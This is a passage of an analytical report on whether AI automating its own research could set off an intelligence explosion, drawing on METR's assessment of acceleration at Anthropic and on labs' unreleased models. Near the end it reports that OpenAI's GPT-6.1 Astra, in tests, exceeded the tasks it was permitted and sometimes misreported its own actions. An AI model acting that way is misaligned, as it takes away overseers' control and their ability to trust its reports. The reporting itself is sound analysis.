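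The value of r depends heavily on the inputs. Some of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected cover only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for this stage improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Other estimates cover everything a developer does to a model. Whitfill and colleagues estimated this broader progress at 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated it at tenfold. If research effort tripled each year, these four rates would give an r of about 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1 respectively. If effort only doubled, which is at the low end of the estimates for growth in staff, a yearly tripling of software efficiency would give an r of 1.6 instead of 1.

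Researchers at Forethought, which studies how advanced AI might arrive, say in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that the evidence on diminishing returns makes progress more likely than not to speed up after full automation. Both Forethought's work and a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and two colleagues suggest that β is above zero, so software progress would slow down if research effort stayed constant. The dispute is about whether a growing AI workforce would more than make up for that slowdown.

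All of these estimates share a weakness. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they calculate it as the improvement that growth in computing power doesn't explain. This method assumes that better algorithms are equally useful at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that they have mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. AI researchers could raise A to 1,000, and capability would stay at 10,000 until the lab had more chips. If real algorithms are anything like this, the historical figures overstate what a lab could do on a fixed stock of chips.

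The estimates of research effort are no more reliable. Companies publish their total headcounts but not how many researchers they employ, and they publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets. Past growth in research effort may also be a poor guide to current growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

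### Experiments need chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu explain that a shortage of chips for experiments stops AI research from speeding itself up only if thinking and computing are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. They don't think the two are obviously strong complements, because researchers with more time to think can design their experiments more carefully and run only the best ones.

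The r needed for software progress to accelerate depends on how well AI researchers can substitute for compute. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of the number of AI researchers and the compute for experiments. Doubling only the researchers then raises effort by 41%, so software progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If researchers counted for a third of the effort instead of half, r would have to be above 3. If they couldn't substitute for compute at all, no value of r would be enough.

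Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to estimate how far labs can substitute one for the other, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products. AI research clearly relies heavily on chips, though a budget that size also leaves clever researchers a lot of room to save compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could settle how far researchers and chips can replace each other by giving teams random amounts of labor and compute. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

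In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as compute, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. Someone who takes both seriously expects AI to spend decades getting slightly smarter, automating slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and using the new chips to get smarter again. *AI 2027* disputes only that compute would hold up AI progress, which is enough for it to forecast a data center full of superintelligent AI in an otherwise unchanged world.

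Skeptics reply that the explosion couldn't start until AI was smarter than human researchers, because only then could it use the chips better than they do. Alexander partly agrees, but he takes the *AI 2027* team's surveys of researchers as a sign that smaller gains would come earlier. He expects these gains to compound into a takeoff of about a year.

But r determines whether these gains compound. A lab with an r of 0.7 also gets a boost from its AI helpers, and each of its later doublings still takes longer than the one before. The survey answers are evidence about the size of the boost, but not much about what happens afterwards.

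### Ideas get harder to find

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued in 2026 that AI progress has sped up but that, as Noahpinion summarizes their case, each unit of progress has cost more research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. That would fit the pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where companies have needed more and more researchers to maintain steady progress.

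An explosion is possible even when ideas get harder to find, because r can still be above 1. To double the efficiency of its software, a lab has to multiply its cumulative research effort by about 1.8 if r is 1.2, and by about 2.7 if r is 0.7. An explosion requires a multiple below 2, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the AI workforce. Garicano and Imas's evidence therefore counts against an explosion only if it shows that the research effort needed for each doubling is rising fast enough. A rise in dollar costs isn't sufficient, because those also reflect changes in salaries and chip prices.

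Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics AI has recently excelled at. In both, he says, a very persistent system that can connect ideas from many neighboring fields finds much that people have missed. He adds that wherever developers can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Once that happens in AI research, he expects each automated researcher to work ten times as fast as a person, day and night, and so to do about fifty times as much work a week.

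Patel's comparison is strongest where results can be checked with few resources. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, because testing a new design takes much more resources. A mathematician's proof needs no experiment. Patel also describes the AI as picking low-hanging fruit, which leaves open what happens once the easy gains run out.

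His factor of fifty raises research effort, R, but doesn't change r. A large enough one-time increase could still put a lab well ahead of its rivals for a time, even if the loop eventually died out. In the example with an r of 0.7, a sudden fiftyfold rise in effort would cut the next doubling from six months to about 12 days. The pace would then fall with each doubling, but software would double about 13 times over the next two years before the pace returned to its original level. This assumes that the fiftyfold increase covers everything research needs, including compute for experiments, so the estimate is probably far too generous.

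The economist Robin Hanson doubts that skill in one field carries over to others. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he observes that a country couldn't get rich by training its people mainly in mathematics and selling the world mathematical advice. He asks whether AI that is superhuman in a few areas could easily learn the rest, or whether developers would have to put great effort into each one. He bets that smart people don't rely on a few general tricks that a machine could copy. If he is right, a lab could have superb AI programmers without AI that is good at everything.

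### The steps that stay slow

The two camps agree that whatever people still do in AI research will limit its overall speed. Progress is also limited by the parts of the software that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that needs two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. Suppose each accounts for 50 of the 100 units of compute that training takes. If AI cuts the compute that one of them needs by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5 units, so the lab has not quite doubled its efficiency. After that, progress depends on the algorithm that AI can't improve. Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses half of what a chip can do can get at most twice as fast.

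*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot can speed up the harvest considerably while there is fruit within its reach. Similarly, a lab would overestimate its future progress if it measured the speed-up while there were still improvements within the agent's reach and assumed it would last.

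Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and optimizing its own code while improving at an ordinary pace in messier work. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI that surpasses the best researchers surpasses everyone else within a few months.

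The narrow kind could still lead to the broad kind. For instance, a system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while customers use it. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, and a forecaster's guess about it probably affects the forecast as much as the value of r does.

### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

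The simple equation assumes that doubling the software doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that researchers might measure: how much software improvements raise a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and how much a higher score raises research effort. They multiply these two by r to get the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, AI progress can speed up without more staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

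One estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, is that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point raises research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

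Nobody has measured that effect, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain is only about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. That puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56.

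A feedback loop below 1 can still speed up progress. Each gain in software produces another 0.56 of a gain, which produces another 0.31, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. As long as the lab keeps adding staff and chips, it could therefore end up progressing more than twice as fast as it would without the feedback. So METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled doesn't by itself show that the loop has passed 1.

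An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If AI had doubled the engineers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4, each of those last points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and say that their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

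The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used here, at which feedback would add only 11% to 25% to the long-run pace of progress. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

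Much of this gap could come from the estimate of how much AI helps researchers. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If these numbers replace Anthropic's fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation and nothing else changes, the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. Both surveys rely on people's impressions of their own work, which are weak evidence about whether an explosion is near.

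Naam also thinks that diminishing returns mean each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up, and that accelerating further would take exponentially more compute and money. He points to OpenAI's records, in which its models often needed help even with short research tasks. In a later post he argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, which would mean a low λ. He expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

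He also expects very fast progress, but he disagrees with *AI 2027* about whether a lab's lead would grow by itself. If the loop is as weak as he describes, the company with the most chips and staff would stay ahead mainly because of those resources.

### Loops that run through chips and money

The software feedback loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, but companies keep buying more. According to Forethought, even if that loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, AI could still set one off by designing better chips or helping to manufacture them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial loop, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research.

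The strengths of these loops add up. Cunningham and colleagues combine the software loop with one in which better AI pays for larger training runs and more data, and another in which it pays for more experiments and more AI researchers. If, hypothetically, the software loop had a strength of 0.56 and the others had strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate, even though no single loop could sustain it. The wider loops are slower because they depend on factories, power stations and investors. They can also meet local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

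A lab that relies on the financial loop can't easily keep its best models to itself, since it needs customers to pay for the next round of chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small obstacles to releasing models would slow the growth of revenue, and therefore of compute. But they note that AI companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money, so a company might hold a model back from the public for a while if its investors believed in the model's abilities.

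## What has been measured inside the laboratories

Until late 2026, public evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from the companies themselves. In August, Anthropic let METR staff study its internal data on research and development (R&D). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably the main reason.

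### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study, which ran from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with the company's training compute, headcount, spending on running AI agents, and its own figures for how much its algorithms had improved. Anthropic kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases withheld information.

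Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analyzing the data. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

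The size of the speed-up surprised many people, including METR's staff. They had reasoned that improvements get harder to find and that progress depends on compute, so a company would need far more of everything else to go much faster. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

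The team still disagreed after seeing the evidence, but most of them now think that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. A well-specified task is one that a program or another model can grade, such as fixing a bug until the software passes its tests.

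### How fast the scores are rising

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That estimate depends on how an analyst draws the earlier trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier trend was actually 14 points a year, the ratio falls to about 1.4, even though the recent models still gain 19. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis.

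When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4 rather than 1.9, and it offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 a less reliable measure of Anthropic's real pace. Naam has a third explanation, that much of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can often copy what others have worked out, and that gets harder once it takes the lead.

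The estimate also depends on models that the public couldn't use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document on abilities and risks published with the model, put the speed-up at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, thezvi points out, one could still argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview.

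Other measures of AI progress have sped up too, and AI researchers may not be the cause. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined. The data fitted best with separate trends for models that reason at length before answering and models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Developers introduced them partway through the period that METR uses as its baseline, so this one change in method could explain part of the measured speed-up. It would not explain why Anthropic's newest models pushed the estimate up again in the autumn of 2026.

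METR lists other reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The speed-up may look larger than it is because AECI mostly contains tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be larger than estimated, since some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

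### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic keeps increasing its training compute, which contributes to progress both before and after the acceleration. But compute can explain the faster pace only if it started to grow faster. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, which saw the training figures, confidently ruled out faster growth in compute.

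If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have improved its models 1.2 times as fast as before. AI help therefore multiplies its progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This figure covers all progress, while the multipliers in *AI 2027* cover only algorithms. If half of progress comes from algorithms, as *AI 2027* assumes, the multiplier on algorithms is about 2.3. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. The comparison is rough because benchmark points are a different unit from algorithmic progress.

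People at Anthropic still direct the research. Employees told METR that AI mainly assists them and rarely does important work on its own. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". Both camps said they expected this before strong AGI, and it leaves open how much faster research would go if people weren't needed.

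The employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

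It is also hard to know what people mean by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward meaning for the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported earlier. The company would be just as happy to give up all AI help if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The essay considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI is that useful. An engineer who finishes a coding task in a tenth of the usual time could honestly report a large gain that doesn't meet this definition.

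According to Naam's summary in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Imas and Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't contradict METR, which excluded only faster growth in training compute as a cause, because Anthropic could have spent more on staff, experiments or running agents.

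If a lab runs ten times as many AI agents because it has rented ten times as many chips, the extra progress comes from AI, as METR says, but also from a larger budget, as Imas and Garicano say. The lab could repeat the gain only by raising more money. If it instead ran ten times as many agents on the same chips because its software had improved, the gain would help produce the next one without new money. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on this second kind of growth, and METR's public evidence doesn't show how much of it there was.

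### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR admits that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

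The missing evidence matters most for predicting further progress. METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk that the pace will rise again. But its staff aren't confident in their present view of the bottlenecks. They changed their minds several times as they received more information, and readers can't find out why.

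Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He thinks Anthropic should meet the standard set by OpenAI, which has published month-by-month data on how its agents perform.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in METR's report on the day it came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He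 also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

His argument is reasonable for methods but weaker for the overall size of the speed-up, because knowing the size would give a competitor little idea of how to achieve it. Anthropic had already disclosed less about the size than it could have. In its public risk report of August 2026, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

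METR (2026) had reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it was small and its questions were coarse, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, now thinks Anthropic has already passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said the promised report would explain where the company stands against that policy.

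### The labs' figures for their own work

Anthropic has produced many numbers for how much AI helps it, and they differ enormously because they count different things.

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 52× | The speed of some training code before and after Claude Mythos Preview worked on it, in April 2026 |
| About 12× | Employees' productivity with and without the newest internal model, by their own estimate, in October 2026 |
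| 8× | Code merged per engineer in the second quarter of 2026, against 2021 to 2025 |
| 1.7× | Growth in AECI scores after October 2025 against growth before, in the Haiku 5.5 system card |
| At least 1.5× | The pace of research, in the Opus 5.5 system card of September 2026 |

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code may be unneeded. Tom's Hardware points out that the June figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

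The lower figures in the table are closer to what a forecaster needs, and they rose over the autumn. The Opus 5.5 card found no sustained doubling of the pace. METR's judgment of about two came roughly six weeks later and drew on data that included newer models. The range around that judgment is 1.3 to 3, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 may reflect better data as much as faster research.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work while people supervise. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the share can't keep multiplying as it did between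 February and August, and the work that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

If Claude does 26% of the work, the pace of research can double only if AI also speeds up the other 74%. Even if Claude did its share instantly, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast if people did the rest at their usual speed. To double the pace, they would also have to work about one and a half times as fast, which seems plausible for people who use AI assistants all day.

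In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

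### Handing over tasks and doing research

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan objected to treating such figures as a measure of progress. He argued that a lab that delegates tasks to AI hasn't automated the process of research and hasn't necessarily sped up progress. For example, a team might hand all its programming to agents and run three times as many experiments, but still need the same senior researchers to work out which results are real. If those researchers were already busy, most of the extra results would wait for review.

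Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The paper reports the two case studies that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in an August essay. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers produced much the same result.

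Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves, which might have made them harder to please. The result still fits what Anthropic's employees told METR, that AI mostly assists and does little of the most important work alone. It also shows how a lab could report a high share of delegated work while its people did nearly all the judging.

METR measured another part of research using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. In about two years, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 separate improvements. In July 2026, METR compared what people and AI agents had to spend for the same gain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an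 hour. Most of that time went to ideas that failed.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and started them from a version that volunteers had already optimized heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR calls the budget at which agents and people achieve the same gain the expenditure horizon. Agents are the better value only below that budget. The highest estimate for any model was $3,300. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

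Anthropic's models made training code 52 times faster, while METR's agents achieved a 1.5% improvement on the speedrun. The two tests used different models and different code, but the starting point probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's models started with code that nobody had optimized, so many easy gains were available, whereas volunteers had already worked on the speedrun code for two years. An AI company's most important training code is presumably closer to the speedrun code, so the speedrun may be the better guide to what agents could add there. Models newer than Opus 4.8 could well do better.

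### Benchmarks against the working day

Naam thinks benchmarks have badly misled forecasters about what AI can do in a lab. METR's chart shows AI completing longer and longer tasks, with Claude Mythos Preview completing tasks of four hours at 80% reliability in early 2026. Other forecasters have used capabilities indexes to extend the chart, and one estimate based on Anthropic's index puts the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours.

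OpenAI and Google have published records of how often their agents succeed at work assigned by their own staff. Naam calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' software. The task lengths he derives from benchmarks are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks agents could complete by a factor of more than 100.

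Some of this gap comes from different definitions of how long a task takes. METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and its staff knew that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. The companies' internal records presumably use the time their own specialists would need. Dividing by the full factor of ten leaves a gap of about three times at OpenAI and four times at Google. AI would close that gap in seven or eight months if the length of tasks it can complete doubles every four months.

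Naam's other claim would therefore matter more if it held up. He finds that task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks or *AI 2027* implied, and concludes that the gap is widening and extra months won't close it. This is the best evidence so far that benchmark scores are rising faster than models' usefulness in research, but it covers only a few months at one company. Researchers may also give a better model vaguer and harder jobs of the same length, so its success rate could stay flat while it became more useful. OpenAI's figures describe individual tasks, and METR's describe the pace of Anthropic's benchmark gains, so both could be right.

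METR is trying to improve its tests. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It covers publicly available models, so it complements the Anthropic study, which used unreleased ones. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Anthropic has the same problem. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer register improvements in the models (Benzinga, 2026). It said this had lowered its confidence that AI wasn't yet doubling the speed of its research.

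### Why r is still unknown

None of this gives a value for r, which compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. METR has published neither growth rate. AECI scores also rise when a company trains with more compute, and Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress. The figures for headcount and spending on agents would help measure research effort, but METR's public estimates don't include a total for it.

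Faster software progress is compatible with very different values of r. Suppose Anthropic's software efficiency used to triple every year and now improves twice as fast, or ninefold a year. If research effort also grows ninefold, r is 1. If effort grows 27-fold, r is about 0.67, and automated research would gradually slow down on a fixed stock of chips. If effort grows only sixfold, r is about 1.2, enough for an explosion. Research effort is probably growing quickly because labs are running many more agents, which makes the low values harder to rule out. The calculation also assumes that both rates are steady, which they clearly weren't at Anthropic in 2026.

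The measured speed-up doesn't establish how strong the loop is either. A strength of only 0.4 would make progress 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as fast, which matches the multiplier implied by METR's two guesses. But with a strength above 1, the speed-up would also pass through 1.7 as it rose. If staff, chips and spending kept growing as before, the speed-up would eventually level off under the weaker loop but keep rising under the stronger one. METR's estimate covers one year, and the faster growth it noticed in recent months has been too brief to tell which is happening.

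## Whether labs keep their best models from the public

METR could tell that Anthropic had sped up partly because it saw test scores for models that no customer could use. Any company that tests a model before selling it has a better one in-house for a while, so an unreleased model doesn't by itself show hoarding. It also matters how long the company waits to release the model, whether its researchers use it in the meantime, and how much faster it makes them. The 2026 cases give fairly good dates for the waits, but much less information about whether researchers used the models and how much faster they worked.

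### Models that companies held back in 2026

The Indian Express lists three recent Anthropic models by the codenames the company gave METR. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, so keeping models unreleased isn't new.

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on August 14 in a 186-page risk report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its staff were already using the model. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, one of the company's own tests, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called this a smaller step than the earlier one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It had no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks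 rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Accounts differ on why Anthropic hasn't released Model 2. Gizchina reports that it passed its safety checks but hadn't been through all of Anthropic's usual pre-release testing. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's website, says Anthropic won't release it because of concerns about the model's goals and about cyberattacks. Gizchina's account is more specific, but if people who follow AI closely can read the same report in two ways, outsiders will rarely be sure of a company's motives.

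According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and Model 4 was still internal. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, six to fourteen weeks after it finished training Model 3. Anthropic seems to have skipped releasing Model 2, which was more than three months old by then, but customers probably lose little if they can buy a newer model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can buy it. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. The company began restricting its strongest models in April with Claude Mythos Preview. According to a reader's guide to that model's system card, this was the first time Anthropic had published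 a system card for a model without putting the model on general sale.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for a shorter time. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had put off parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI later wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that its staff had the model "weeks before launch". On September 3 OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was on general sale about a week after launch, but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

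GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it on September 28 (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI went on refining the underlying model for later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers therefore got a successor between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October release of GPT-6.1.

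In the last case, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, written by a model it hadn't released. It presented them as a way of sharing progress, which explains why it published the papers but not why it kept the model. A company can evidently release a model's results without releasing the model. It could also keep a model that does AI research to itself, and it would have much less reason to publish that model's results.

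| Model | When the company had it | When outsiders could use it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July | Not by mid-November | More than 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August or September | November 9, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 6 to 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September or October | Not by mid-November | At least 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Weeks before launch | September 3, on general sale about a week later | Weeks |
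| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September | Never, but GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 | 7 weeks from cancellation to successor |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By October | Not when the manuscripts came out | Unknown |

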